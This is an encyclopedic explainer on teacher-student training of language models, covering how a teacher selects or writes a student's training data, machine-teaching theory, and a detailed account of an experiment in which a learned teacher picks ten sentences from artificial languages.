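# Teacher-student training of language models: choosing the student's data and checking what the student learns

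## What it means for one language model to teach another

In teacher-student training, a model called the teacher helps decide what text a language model, called the student, trains on. The teacher, which can also be a procedure built around a model, selects the student's training text from a larger stock, puts it in order, or writes it. Some teachers are small networks that only score sentences, while others are large models that rewrite web pages in bulk. Developers use teachers partly because usable human-written text is running short, and partly because a small, well-chosen set of examples can sometimes train a student as well as a much larger random set.

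The words "teacher" and "student" are metaphors. Neither model needs any representation of the other. Text, or numbers attached to text, passes between them, and the student learns from this data through ordinary training.

### Training by prediction and training by reward

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). During training, it does this at each position in a very large body of text. The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. Gradient descent then adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call this self-supervised training because the text itself supplies the correct answers. Whoever chooses the text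 therefore also chooses the answers that training pushes the student towards.

The usual measure of how well a model predicts text it has not trained on is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. If a model gives the four tokens of a test the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the losses are 0.69, 1.39, 2.08 and 1.39. Their average is 1.39, and e to the power 1.39 is about 4. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and 1 is perfect. If the third probability had been 1/2048 instead of 1/8, the perplexity would have been 16, so a single token to which the model gave a very low probability can dominate the score on a short test. Jurafsky and Martin caution that perplexity also depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so it is safe to compare only models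 that split text the same way.

The first and longest round of this training is pretraining. Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on new data, often a much smaller amount. Developers typically fine-tune on instructions paired with good responses, then train the model to produce responses that people prefer. A teacher can supply data at any of these stages.

That last stage often uses reinforcement learning, which doesn't require a correct next token. *Lecture 1* of the RLHF Book describes a reinforcement learning problem in terms of states, actions and a reward for each action, with the aim of collecting as much reward as possible over time. The policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state, and is usually a set of probabilities. Training tries out actions and makes the well-rewarded ones more probable. This method can train a student, whose actions are answers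 and whose rewards come from a checker. It can also train a teacher by adjusting its teaching policy, which chooses data and is rewarded based on the student's results.

### The loop and its budget

Ter Hoeve, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interactive Language Modeling*, modeled a loop between two networks on the exchange between a caregiver and a child, and tried it in a small experiment with a best strategy fixed in advance. In each round, the teacher provides text up to a fixed limit, the budget. The student trains on that text and then takes an exam, a held-out test made of different text. The exam score goes back to the teacher as feedback, and it serves as the reward if the teaching policy is learned. The score was the negative of the student's perplexity, so better prediction on the exam meant a higher reward.

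If the feedback is a single average score, it shows whether this selection worked better than the last one, but not which sentences helped. Scores for each item or skill give more information. In many large training projects, the teacher gets no automatic feedback. Engineers set the teaching policy beforehand, look at the exam results, and change the policy by hand.

Without a budget limiting how many sentences the teacher can send, there is hardly any teaching to study. A teacher choosing five sentences from a stock of 20 has 15,504 possible selections. If it can send all 20, it has only the order left to decide, and the student's score does not measure how well the teacher chooses. A shared budget also keeps comparisons fair, since one teacher could otherwise beat another by sending more.

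Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, write the problem down in a form that fits most of the methods in this field:

choose the data D to minimise TeachingRisk(student), subject to TeachingCost(D) ≤ B, where student = the result of training on D.

Here B is the budget. The risk can be the student's error on an evaluation set (the exam). The cost can be the number of examples, or a measure that reflects how some examples take more effort to learn than others; ter Hoeve and colleagues state their long-term objective in bits transmitted. The last clause of the formula takes the most computation, because evaluating a selection requires training a student on it, and a teacher that learns by trial and error needs many students before its policy settles.

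### Four neighbouring ideas

In distillation, the student trains to reproduce the teacher's outputs, either as finished text or as the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. The probabilities carry more information. If a teacher gives 60 per cent to "sofa", 30 per cent to "couch" and almost nothing to "river", the student can learn from a single position in the text that the first two words are close substitutes. NVIDIA used a version of this for the open model described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), in which more than ten specialised teachers gave token-by-token guidance on text the student had produced. Distillation does not determine which texts the teacher and student should work through.

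A curriculum is a deliberate order of training examples, often from easy to hard. Zhu and colleagues cite a proof that, for some simple classifiers, learning has better convergence guarantees when clear-cut examples come before borderline ones. The evidence for language models is more mixed. Ter Hoeve and colleagues cite studies in which an ordering helped and one in which not all intuitive orderings worked. NVIDIA's two-phase curriculum for Nemotron 3 Ultra favours diversity in the first 15 trillion tokens and quality in the last 5 trillion, rather than ordering the data by difficulty.

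In active learning, the learner chooses which examples to have labelled, even though the labeller may know the subject perfectly. A typical system searches a pool of unlabelled examples, picks those it is least certain about, and requests their labels.

In machine teaching, a teacher who already knows the target looks for the smallest set of examples that will lead the learner to it. Zhu and colleagues compare this with random examples and active learning on a toy task. The learner must locate a hidden threshold between 0 and 1 to within 0.001, given that numbers below it are labelled "no" and numbers above it "yes". With random examples, the typical gap between neighbours shrinks only in inverse proportion to their number, so the learner needs about 1,000. An active learner can halve the remaining interval with every question, so it needs about ten. A teacher who knows the threshold needs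 only two examples, one just below it and one just above, whatever the required precision.

Zhu and colleagues use the example of a geologist to explain why a teacher who already knows the answer would still teach by example. The geologist can sort rocks correctly but cannot put that ability directly into a student's head, and so can only choose which rocks to show. A teacher model is in a similar position because it usually cannot write a skill into another model's weights and has to teach through training data.

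The two-example lesson works because the teacher knows how the learner learns. Suppose the target is the line y = 2x. If the learner fits the best line through the origin, one example on the line, x = 1 and y = 2, is enough. But many learning procedures include a penalty that pulls estimates towards zero. With a penalty weight of 1, the same example leaves the learner with y = x, half the right slope. To produce the right slope, the teacher has to show a false example, x = 1 and y = 4. The best teaching data therefore depends on the learner. Language models are among the harder learners to teach because they are close to what Zhu and colleagues call a blackbox, where the teacher supplies data and observes a score but has no formula for how one leads to the other.

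### The teacher's reasons and the student's rule

Much of what happens between the data and the score is hidden, so a rising score is not enough to establish whether the teacher picks data for the property that matters, or whether the student has learned the rule the designers intended. Either can be true without the other.

Suppose a tutor can assign only ten workbook pages to prepare a child for a test of word problems, in which the child must work out whether to add or subtract. The tutor picks ten blue pages because earlier pupils who worked through blue pages did well. In this edition, the publisher happens to print the word problems on blue paper. The child learns to work out what each problem asks for, and does well on this test and on any other. The child has learned the intended rule, but the tutor chose the pages by colour, and that method will fail as soon as the publisher changes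 the paper.

A more careful tutor picks the same ten pages for another child because they contain word problems. This child notices that the word "altogether" appears in every addition problem and in no subtraction problem, and so adds whenever it appears. The test comes from the same publisher, and the child gets full marks. Then someone asks a new question: Ann and Ben have 12 apples altogether, and 5 are Ann's, so how many are Ben's? The child answers 17. The tutor chose well, but the child learned a shortcut, which is a pattern that works as well as real understanding on the test but fails on other problems.

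Both children worked through the same pages and got the same marks, so we can't tell the two cases apart by their marks. To check the tutor, we have to offer pages whose colour doesn't match their content in the usual way and see which ones the tutor picks. To check the child, we have to set problems in which the word doesn't go with its usual operation. Ter Hoeve and colleagues, who studied the teacher, found such tests hard to design even for artificial languages, because what a student learns from one kind of sentence may also help with another. A poor selection of sentences can therefore still get a respectable score.

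### Why the questions matter for current models

Language models now write or filter much of the text that other models train on. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) calls synthetic data "a standard component" of training. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for the Trinity family of open models, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web documents. The largest Trinity model drew on a mix of 20 trillion tokens. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, quality-filtered and synthetic web text makes up about 49 per cent of the first training phase and 38 per cent of the second. NVIDIA combines the two kinds in each figure, so it is unclear how much of the text models wrote.

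One widely used filter scores web pages from 0 to 5 for educational quality, based on a teacher model's judgements. Niklaus and colleagues trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on various collections and tested them on the same 12 benchmarks. Training on pages that scored 4 or 5 gave an average of 11.82, compared with 8.83 for pages that scored 0 or 1. But training on DCLM, a web collection curated by other means, gave an average of 13.77. Evidently the filter tracks something useful, but educational quality is not the same as usefulness to the student.

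The same study found that the instruction given to the teacher usually mattered more than the teacher's size. When a model with 1 billion parameters rewrote web pages as mathematical word problems, students trained on an equal mix of these problems and original pages scored 15.31 on average. When a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family did the rewriting, the average was 14.76. A larger teacher did help with a more complicated rewriting prompt, but only up to a point.

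NVIDIA generated practice questions from the training portions of many public benchmarks, excluding the test portions, and designed them to preserve the subject, difficulty and answer format of the originals. In a trial run, adding these questions raised the student's score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, from 30.8 to 41.9, while its average score in mathematics barely changed. The large gain on GPQA may reflect more scientific knowledge or better reasoning, but also practice with that form of question. A test that kept the science and changed the form would help distinguish these explanations.

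## A worked experiment in which a teacher picks ten sentences

When a teacher model filters billions of web pages, nobody knows the ideal selection. Ter Hoeve and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing languages so simple that they could say in advance which sentences a good teacher should pick. Their experiment needed no more than four graphics cards and is small enough to follow from the teacher's first choice to the student's score. The researchers posted the study in December 2021 and revised it in September 2022.

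### The caregiver comparison and the road map

Children learn to speak by talking with people who already can. Caregivers may use child-directed speech, and children try out words to get a response. A language model only gets text to predict, which ter Hoeve and colleagues thought was an unnatural way to learn a language. They called their alternative, the teacher-student loop, "interactive language modeling". They acknowledged that child-directed speech varies between cultures and that researchers still debate its effects, so the comparison with children is a source of ideas rather than evidence that the method works. For practical use, they suggested that a teacher fluent in one domain could teach it to a student trained in another, and that a person could take the student's place in a language-learning app.

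The study sets out a road map for this programme, with several levels of ambition for each part of the loop. A teacher can select sentences from a stock or write its own, with or without a record of what it has sent and what the student can do. A student can train on everything it receives, or it can pick out what is useful, decide when to stop, and produce sentences to see how the teacher reacts. The teacher can deliver the data all at once or in small batches with exams between them. The environment, meaning their shared language, can range from random strings of letters to unrestricted human text. The exam can measure prediction in general or a particular skill, such as grammar. The study also proposes marking the teacher separately on how accurately it selects the best way of teaching.

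The experiment takes the simplest option at nearly every point. The teacher selects sentences from a stock, keeps no record, sends everything at once and gets back a single average score. This process keeps very little of the conversation between caregiver and child. *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch* (2024), in which the student has to produce language and the teacher corrects it, classes the experiment as early work with a passive student.

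### How the teacher chooses and learns

The teacher picks ten sentences from a stock of 100 different ones. There are about 1.7 × 10^13 ways to do this, too many to try them all, so the teacher has to learn which features make a sentence worth sending.

It starts with a small language model that stands in for a native speaker and was pretrained on 100 other sentences of the same language. This model turns each sentence in the stock into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the sentence. A second network, with a single layer, turns the embedding into a score. This network is the teaching policy, and it is the only part that changes as the teacher learns. Because the same network scores all 100 sentences in the stock, what it learns from one sentence also affects the scores of others with similar embeddings.

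Next, the teacher draws ten sentences at random, with higher-scoring sentences more likely to be drawn, and a new student trains on them for a fixed number of steps. The student then takes an exam of ten sentences that appear neither in the stock nor in the teacher's own training data. The teacher's reward is the negative of the student's perplexity on this exam, so a perplexity of 20 gives a reward of −20 and a perplexity of 700 gives −700.

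The teacher repeats this with several students in each round, drawing a separate lesson for each. A single student's exam score is a noisy signal because two equally good lessons can produce quite different scores. Averaging over 12 students reduces the random error by a factor of about 3.5, the square root of 12.

Ter Hoeve and colleagues always graded the student's last version, rather than saving the model at several points in training and keeping the version that did best on a validation set, as engineers often do. They based this choice on the comparison with caregivers, who can neither look inside a child's brain nor undo what the child has learned.

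To turn rewards into better choices, the teacher uses REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992. The quantity to increase is the expected reward, which is the sum over all possible lessons of the lesson's probability times its reward. Changing the policy's weights changes the probabilities. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the gradient of the expected reward is itself an average over lessons, and the teacher can estimate it from the few lessons it has drawn:

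change in the weights = learning rate × reward × gradient of log p(lesson).

This formula doesn't use anything inside the student, so REINFORCE suits a student that is a blackbox to its teacher. All the rewards here are negative, so every lesson the teacher tries becomes less likely, but a lesson that scored −700 loses far more probability than one that scored −20. Because the probabilities must add up to one, the better lessons become more likely over many rounds.

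Ter Hoeve and colleagues added entropy regularisation, a bonus for keeping the probabilities spread out, which discourages the policy from settling on a few sentences before it has tried the rest. They also tested gradient-free optimisers, but found REINFORCE more flexible.

### Drawing ten different sentences

To choose a lesson, the teacher first converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. It then draws ten different sentences at random, favoring those with higher probabilities.

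The Gumbel top-k trick does this in one pass. For each sentence, the computer draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and adds −log(−log U) to the logarithm of the sentence's probability. It then keeps the ten sentences with the highest totals. The added noise follows the Gumbel distribution, which is bell-like but lopsided. Vieira described the method in a 2014 blog post, *Gumbel-max trick and weighted reservoir sampling*, after noticing that it is equivalent to an older algorithm for sampling from a stream of data.

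Suppose there are only three sentences, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a budget of two. The logarithms of the probabilities are −0.69, −1.20 and −1.61. If the random numbers are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, the noise is −0.19, 0.67 and 1.50, and the totals are −0.88, −0.53 and −0.11. C and B have the highest totals, so they form the lesson, even though A is the most probable sentence. With other random numbers, the lesson would usually include A.

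*Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2019) proves that the result has exactly the same distribution as drawing the sentences one at a time without replacement, rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to one after each draw. The chance of drawing A and then B is 0.5 × 0.3/0.5 = 0.30. The chance of drawing B and then A is 0.3 × 0.5/0.7 = 0.21, so the probability of drawing the pair in either order is 0.51.

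### A shortcut in the gradient

REINFORCE needs the logarithm of the probability of the chosen lesson. In their appendix, ter Hoeve and colleagues derive it in a different way. They start from drawing with replacement, where the same sentence can come up twice, and then condition on all the draws being different. This is like drawing two sentences, discarding the lesson if they are the same, and starting again. The probability of a pair is then proportional to the product of the two sentences' probabilities. For the three sentences above, the two methods give these results:

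| Pair | Product rule | Drawing one after another |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| A and C | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| B and C | 0.19 | 0.16 |

The product rule therefore approximates what the Gumbel method draws, fairly closely in this example. The next step in the derivation matters more. Converting products to probabilities requires dividing by the chance that all the draws differ, which is 0.62 here, but the appendix drops this divisor and adds up the logarithms of the individual probabilities.

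Leaving out the divisor changes the direction in which the policy moves, because the divisor depends on the policy. It is 0.67 when three sentences are equally likely, and 0.185 when their probabilities are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. If the divisor were a constant, dropping it would be harmless, because constants have no gradient.

We can calculate the size of the error for the small case. The shortened formula changes a sentence's score by the learning rate times the reward times a difference. That difference is 1 if the sentence was in the lesson, or 0 if it was not, minus the budget times the sentence's probability. Sentence A is in 84 per cent of lessons, while the budget times its probability is 2 × 0.5 = 1, so the difference averages −0.16. For B and C it averages +0.08 and +0.09. Now suppose that every lesson earns the same reward of −100. There is nothing to learn, so the correct update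 averages zero, but the shortened formula raises A's score by 16 times the learning rate on average and lowers the other two. Because the reward is always negative, the error always favours the sentence that is already most probable.

Restoring the divisor would remove most of this error, though not all, because the Gumbel method doesn't draw sentences according to the product rule. Kool and colleagues' formula for an ordered draw is exact and takes almost no computation. It multiplies the ten probabilities in the order the sentences were drawn, dividing each by the total probability still in the pool just before that draw.

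Another common remedy is to subtract the average reward before each update. The shortened formula then raises the score of any sentence whose presence in a lesson is associated with above-average results, which is sensible even if it isn't the exact gradient. Ter Hoeve and colleagues do not describe such a subtraction, and they did not include their code with the 2022 workshop version, so outsiders can't check whether the program follows the appendix exactly.

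The flaw probably did little harm to the results. The error disappears when the sentences the policy is choosing among are equally likely, as they roughly are at the start, and the entropy bonus works against it when their probabilities differ. Also, a policy that merely reinforced its early choices would settle on the right kind of sentence only by chance, and the experiment could directly detect a failure to do so.

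### Two tasks with a known answer

In Task 1, the language has two separate vocabularies, which represent two domains of a natural language. Each of the 100 sentences is a random string of ten letters. Half use only the letters a to j, and the other half use only letters from k onwards. The exam uses the letters a to j, so the teacher's best strategy is to send only sentences from that half. Each student trains for 400 steps.

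The sentences in Task 2 all use the letters a to j but differ in structure. In a single-repetition sentence, such as "a d a d", the same letter never appears twice in a row. In a double-repetition sentence, such as "a a d d", letters come in pairs. Sentences are between two and ten letters long. Only 20 of the 100 sentences have single repetitions, but the exam consists entirely of single-repetition sentences, so the best strategy is to choose the whole lesson from those 20. Each student trains for 300 steps.

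Ter Hoeve and colleagues chose the 400 and 300 steps by training one model beforehand to find when it began to overfit, that is, to memorise the sentences in its lesson and do worse on new ones. They stopped there to give the teacher a clear signal.

In Task 1, about one random lesson in 1,700 consists entirely of the right sentences, compared with about one in 94 million in Task 2. The teacher can improve without finding a perfect lesson, because it can learn from lessons with one or two more good sentences than usual, but in Task 2 it starts much further from a perfect lesson.

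### How much the choice of sentences matters

Before training a teacher, ter Hoeve and colleagues measured how well students did under three fixed strategies. The oracle draws ten sentences at random from the right kind, the random strategy draws from the whole stock, and the worst case draws only from the wrong kind. They ran each strategy with five random seeds, the starting numbers that determine a program's random choices. For each seed, they drew five lessons and trained one student on each. The tables give the average exam perplexity of the five students, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

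Task 1, two vocabularies:

| Seed | Oracle | Random | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6639 | 15.0 ± 5.4 | 193.9 ± 100.3 | 84,600 ± 46,900 |
| 7519 | 44.4 ± 58.9 | 683.1 ± 634.3 | 70,300 ± 37,300 |
| 1007 | 69.0 ± 87.5 | 742.5 ± 159.8 | 81,700 ± 42,600 |
| 4520 | 15.7 ± 4.6 | 160.9 ± 217.7 | 47,800 ± 26,700 |
| 4527 | 23.7 ± 21.4 | 307.1 ± 295.1 | 66,900 ± 19,800 |

Task 2, two structures:

| Seed | Oracle | Random | Worst case |
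|---|---|---|---|
| 6639 | 7.0 ± 1.5 | 119.0 ± 56.5 | 595.3 ± 297.9 |
| 7519 | 7.6 ± 2.3 | 162.8 ± 201.9 | 317.2 ± 235.8 |
| 1007 | 7.9 ± 1.1 | 234.1 ± 192.0 | 508.1 ± 155.7 |
| 4520 | 6.8 ± 0.6 | 161.7 ± 190.6 | 299.6 ± 124.2 |
| 4527 | 9.4 ± 3.1 | 342.1 ± 241.4 | 432.8 ± 72.1 |

The oracle wins with every seed in both tasks. Averaged over the seeds, random lessons give a perplexity about 12 times as high as oracle lessons in Task 1 and about 26 times as high in Task 2. So choosing the ten sentences well makes a large difference, as it must if the teacher is to learn from the reward.

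The other two strategies also rank in the same order for every seed, but the gap between them is much narrower in Task 2. With seed 4527, random lessons came out at 342, worse than the worst-case average for two of the other seeds.

Many of the standard deviations are at least as large as the averages. Perplexity cannot fall below 1, so a result such as 44.4 ± 58.9 means that one or two students did very badly while the rest did fairly well. The teacher has to learn from this same noisy measure. Using the average loss as the reward, instead of its exponential, would have made the extreme values less extreme.

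Worst-case lessons leave the student far worse off in Task 1 than in Task 2. In Task 1, they contain only letters from k onwards, none of which are in the exam, so the student gives the exam's letters tiny probabilities. In Task 2, even the wrong sentences teach the student which letters exist. They also teach it something about which letters follow each other, because "a a d d" contains the sequence "a d". Ter Hoeve and colleagues found that about a third of the neighbouring pairs of letters in worst-case Task 2 lessons also occurred in the exam. No sequence of three letters did, because any three neighbours in a double-repetition sentence include a doubled letter.

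### What the teacher learned

In Task 1, the teacher converged on the oracle's strategy. The students' perplexity fell to the oracle's level, and the share of exam-vocabulary sentences in the lessons rose from about half to 100%. Ter Hoeve and colleagues tried 1, 6, 12 and 24 students per round, and chose 12 for Task 2 to balance stable learning against the computation required.

How quickly the teacher learned depended on which of two embeddings ter Hoeve and colleagues used. One averages the vectors that the teacher's language model stores for individual letters. The other averages the model's last hidden layer, the numbers it computes at each position just before predicting the next letter. In Task 1, the teacher learned the oracle's strategy with both, but the hidden-layer embedding was clearly better, and with it the teacher converged within 40 rounds. The hidden-layer embedding also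 separated the two kinds of sentence more cleanly when plotted on a two-dimensional map.

The Task 2 experiment used only the hidden layer. The alternative, an average of letter vectors, ignores order. "A d a d" and "a a d d" contain the same letters the same number of times, so their averages are identical and no policy could tell them apart. The hidden layer preserves some information about order because the numbers at each position depend on the letters before it. A single-layer policy can do little more than weight the numbers it receives, so the relevant difference must already be present in the embedding.

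In Task 2, the teacher moved steadily towards the oracle's strategy but did not reach it in the experiment's roughly 400 rounds. Ter Hoeve and colleagues offer two explanations. The policy has a harder distinction to learn, because the two structures lie closer together than the two vocabularies do, even in the hidden layer. The reward is also less informative, because students do quite well on an even mix of the two structures, as earlier trials had shown.

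The second explanation fits the way the task is built. A random lesson contains about two single-repetition sentences out of ten. Going from two to five improves the exam score a lot, which strongly rewards the teacher for the change. Going from five to ten improves it much less, and the erratic scores can easily hide that gain. Ter Hoeve and colleagues did not separate the two explanations. They could have done so by giving the policy a label for each sentence's structure instead of the embedding. If the teacher had still stalled, the weak reward would have been the cause.

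### Why the languages had to be simple

The even mix was also a problem for the experiment's design. If half of the stock had been single-repetition sentences, random lessons would have contained about five of them, and students would have done well without a teacher choosing the sentences. The experimenters could then have learned almost nothing about the teacher from a high exam score. They chose a 20 to 80 split so that students given random lessons would score visibly worse than students given good ones.

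Ter Hoeve and colleagues wanted to know whether the teacher was "right for the right reasons", so they needed a task in which they could name the right choice beforehand and count how often the teacher made it. They had trouble finding such tasks, because a student may learn something from one structure that helps it with another. That is welcome if the only goal is a good score, but it makes the right choice harder to name in advance.

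That count is the most useful measurement in the study. In Task 2, if a teacher sends six good sentences out of ten, its students could score nearly as well as the oracle's, and the teacher would look almost perfect if judged by the exam alone. The share of single-repetition sentences shows how much the teacher could still improve, but it doesn't measure what the students learned.

### Costs and limits

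The experiment uses very little data, with 100 sentences to choose from, ten in a lesson and ten in the exam. Ter Hoeve and colleagues tested only one budget. They left for later work other sizes and a flexible budget that would let the teacher stop when the student needed no more sentences.

The same exam supplied both the reward and the reported results. With thousands of attempts at its ten sentences, a teacher could in principle learn to favour material that suits those sentences in particular. The share of right sentences offers some protection against misreading the result, but a second exam not used for the reward would have been a stronger check.

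The policy takes only the sentence as input, so once trained, it draws every student's lessons from the same probabilities, whatever that student already knows. This was enough here because all the students had the same design and started with no knowledge. Adapting to students with different designs or prior knowledge is planned, but the experiment did not attempt it.

The most serious obstacle to using the method at scale is the number of students it requires. One teacher in Task 2 needed 12 students in each of about 400 rounds, or some 4,800 in total, and the five seeds together needed about 24,000. Ter Hoeve and colleagues could train six students at once on a single graphics card because the models and lessons were so small. They considered this much computation justified for a first step, partly because a trained teacher can be reused, and suggested making the students learn more efficiently.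 Even a dozen complete runs would be impractical for a student that takes weeks to train on thousands of processors, so a teacher at that scale has to get its feedback from smaller students, shorter runs or a less computationally demanding estimate of how useful a text is.

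## Oracle, random and worst-case teaching as yardsticks

A student's exam score alone doesn't show how well the teacher chose. If a student reaches a perplexity of 20 after training on ten chosen sentences, ten random ones might have done as well, or a better ten might have brought it down to 7. A fair judgement compares the teacher, at the same budget, with random selection and with an oracle, a strategy that uses knowledge a real teacher lacks to show what good teaching can achieve. Researchers have built oracles from different kinds of knowledge, and the kind they used determines what a comparison can prove.

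### Building the answer into the task

Ter Hoeve and colleagues knew the right type of sentence in advance because they invented the languages and wrote the exam in only one type. This kind of oracle doesn't require a theory of how the student learns, but it does need testing, so they used random and worst-case lessons to check that the favoured type helps.

Their oracle draws its ten sentences at random from the right type, though, so it isn't the best possible teacher. In Task 2, 20 sentences have the exam's structure, which allows 184,756 oracle lessons, and some are bound to be better. About 70 per cent of the neighbouring letter pairs in oracle lessons also occurred in the exam, compared with about 40 per cent in random lessons. A teacher that stayed within the right type and looked for more useful pairs could beat the oracle, at least on this exam.

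### Deriving the smallest lesson

For a simple enough learner, theory can supply the best lesson. Sally Goldman and Michael Kearns introduced the central quantity, the teaching dimension, in 1995. For a single rule, it is the smallest number of labelled examples that only this rule fits, out of all the rules the learner considers. For a whole class of rules, it is the number needed for the rule that is hardest to teach:

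TD(rule) = the size of the smallest lesson D that leaves only this rule

TD(class) = the largest TD(rule) in the class.

Suppose a learner must find a threshold among the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, where every number at or above the threshold is labeled "yes" and every number below it "no". If the threshold is 400, the example "400, yes" rules out every higher threshold and leaves 400 candidates. The example "399, no" rules out every lower threshold and leaves 601. Together, the two examples leave 400 as the only possible threshold. Thresholds of 1 and 1,000 need just one example, because there are no candidates to rule out on one side. The teaching dimension of the class is therefore 2, and it would still be 2 if the numbers ran to a million. If the threshold can be any real number, no finite set of examples identifies it exactly.

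No teacher can do better than this if the learner keeps every rule that fits the data and discards the rest. This may not hold for other learners, such as one with a penalty that pulls its estimates towards zero.

Zhu and colleagues point out that the definition also has to exclude prior agreements. If the teacher and the learner number all the rules and all the examples in the same order, the teacher can convey rule 57 by showing example 57. One example is then always enough, but that number reflects the shared numbering rather than teaching.

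Finding the smallest lesson can be computationally intractable even for simple learners. A language model doesn't keep a list of candidate rules to eliminate, so nobody can calculate its teaching dimension in this way.

### The omniscient teacher

Each training example moves a neural network's weights from where the previous example left them. *Iterative Machine Teaching* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2017) studies teachers that pick one example at a time for such a learner. Its omniscient teacher has access to the target weights and to the student's current weights, loss function and learning rate, so it can calculate how each example would move the student's weights before showing the student any examples.

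If w stands for the current weights, w* for the target, η for the learning rate and g for the gradient that an example produces, the squared distance to the target after one step is

‖w − w*‖² + η²‖g‖² − 2η⟨w − w*, g⟩.

The teacher picks the example that minimizes the sum of the last two terms. Liu and colleagues call ‖g‖² the difficulty of an example and the inner product ⟨w − w*, g⟩ its usefulness, so the teacher favors examples that are useful but not too difficult.

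Suppose the student has one weight, now at 0, and the target is 2. The learning rate is 0.1 and the loss is half the squared error. The teacher can show x = 1, 3 or 5, each with the correct answer 2x. Showing x = 1 moves the weight to 0.2, x = 3 moves it to 1.8, and x = 5 overshoots to 5. The squared distance to the target starts at 4 and becomes 3.24, 0.04 or 9, so the teacher shows x = 3.

Liu and colleagues proved that the omniscient teacher never converges more slowly than random examples if, of any two students, the one closer to the target is still at least as close after each has had its best next example. In their experiments, the omniscient teacher was consistently faster than a teacher without access to the student's weights. Students given the omniscient teacher's examples in random order learned more slowly, so part of the benefit came from the order.

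The omniscient teacher doesn't set an upper limit, because choosing the best example at each step may not produce the best sequence. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that nobody can search every sequence, because even 50 steps with a pool of 100 examples allow 10^100 of them. *An Optimal Control Approach to Sequential Machine Teaching* (Lessard, Zhang and Zhu, 2018) used control theory to find shorter sequences for a linear learner. In one task, the omniscient teacher's rule took 10,581 steps to reach the target, heading straight for the target took 2,849, and the sequence from the paper's solver took 346. The omniscient teacher's rule made fast progress at first, but it led the student into a region where no example could move it far toward the target.

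A real teacher would have to estimate most of what the omniscient teacher knows. *Iterative Machine Teaching without Teachers* (2020) suggests estimating the target weights from the labelled examples, and each student's starting weights from its first answers. In *Curriculum Design for Teaching via Demonstrations*, Yengera, Devidze and colleagues (2021) describe a teacher that doesn't need to know the student's update rule. It shows the demonstration with the highest ratio of probability under the teacher's policy to probability under the student's. The teacher only needs to see how the student currently behaves, and they prove that the method converges quickly for one type of learner.

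### Telling the teacher about the student

An oracle can also be an ordinary teacher given one extra piece of information. *Toward In-Context Teaching* (Ross and Andreas, 2024) simulates students with misconceptions. In each round, the teacher poses a problem, the student guesses, and the teacher reveals the answer. Some teachers have to work out the misconception from the guesses, while "known student" versions are told it at the start.

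There are three tasks:

- **Fractions.** One type of student treats multiplication like addition, and so answers 2/5 to 1/5 × 2/5. The other treats addition like multiplication.
- **Verbs.** Students learn which past-tense ending an English verb takes. Each of the four types knows every class of ending except one, such as the "-ied" of "fried".
- **Functions.** Students learn a function that multiplies a number by a and adds b, but is undefined for some inputs. One type has the wrong value of b, and the other is wrong about which inputs are undefined.

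The simulated students are Bayesian. Each starts with a probability for every rule it considers, and its misconception is a high starting probability for a wrong rule. After each example, it multiplies each rule's probability by the probability of the answer under that rule, then rescales the results so they sum to one. Ross and Andreas scored a teacher by the probability its students gave to the right rule over the whole lesson of 40 or 50 examples.

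Their non-adaptive teacher guesses the student's type once and keeps that guess. At each step, it picks the example that would most raise the probability a student of that type assigns to the right rule. ATOM, the method they propose, chooses examples the same way but revises its estimate of the student's type after every answer. They also tested a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 with a prompt describing the possible types.

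ATOM did almost as well as the non-adaptive teacher that was given the student's true type, so the students' answers evidently contained most of the information needed to identify their misconceptions. GPT-4 beat random selection but fell short of ATOM, even in the "known student" version, where its prompt gave the student's type. Poor diagnosis therefore can't explain all of the shortfall, and GPT-4 must also have chosen less useful examples. Without the "known student" version, the experiment could not have separated these two weaknesses.

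GPT-4 was also poor at diagnosing the student's type, at least for functions. When Ross and Andreas asked it for the type after ten examples, it was right 64 per cent of the time, but after 40 examples its accuracy fell to 53 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

For functions, Ross and Andreas also measured how early each teacher showed the critical examples, the only ones that expose the student's misconception. If a student believes that the function is defined for numbers above 4, and the true limit is 2, only 3 and 4 can reveal the mistake. ATOM picked such examples about as early as the teacher that had been given the student's type.

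The ranking was different with human students. In the functions task, ATOM and GPT-4 both beat random selection and did about equally well, even though ATOM identified the student's type 71 per cent of the time and GPT-4 only 53 per cent. ATOM's model of a learner matches the simulated students exactly but probably fits people less well, a weakness shared by any oracle tested only on simulated students.

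### Training the teacher on better data

In *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*, Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023) gave the teacher a different advantage by training it on data without a misleading clue. The student, an image classifier rather than a language model, had to recognise blond hair, but in its training photographs an artificial mark, such as a copyright tag, went along with the hair colour. In the most extreme case, the mark and the hair colour matched in every photograph. The student then scored almost perfectly on similar photographs, but its accuracy on balanced photographs fell to as low as 50 per cent, no better than chance.

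Counterfactual knowledge distillation first alters a photograph until the student changes its answer. The teacher then judges whether the hair colour has changed. The altered photograph joins the training data with the new label if it has, or with the old label if only the mark has changed. The student trains again on the enlarged set, and over several rounds the added photographs break the link between the mark and the answer.

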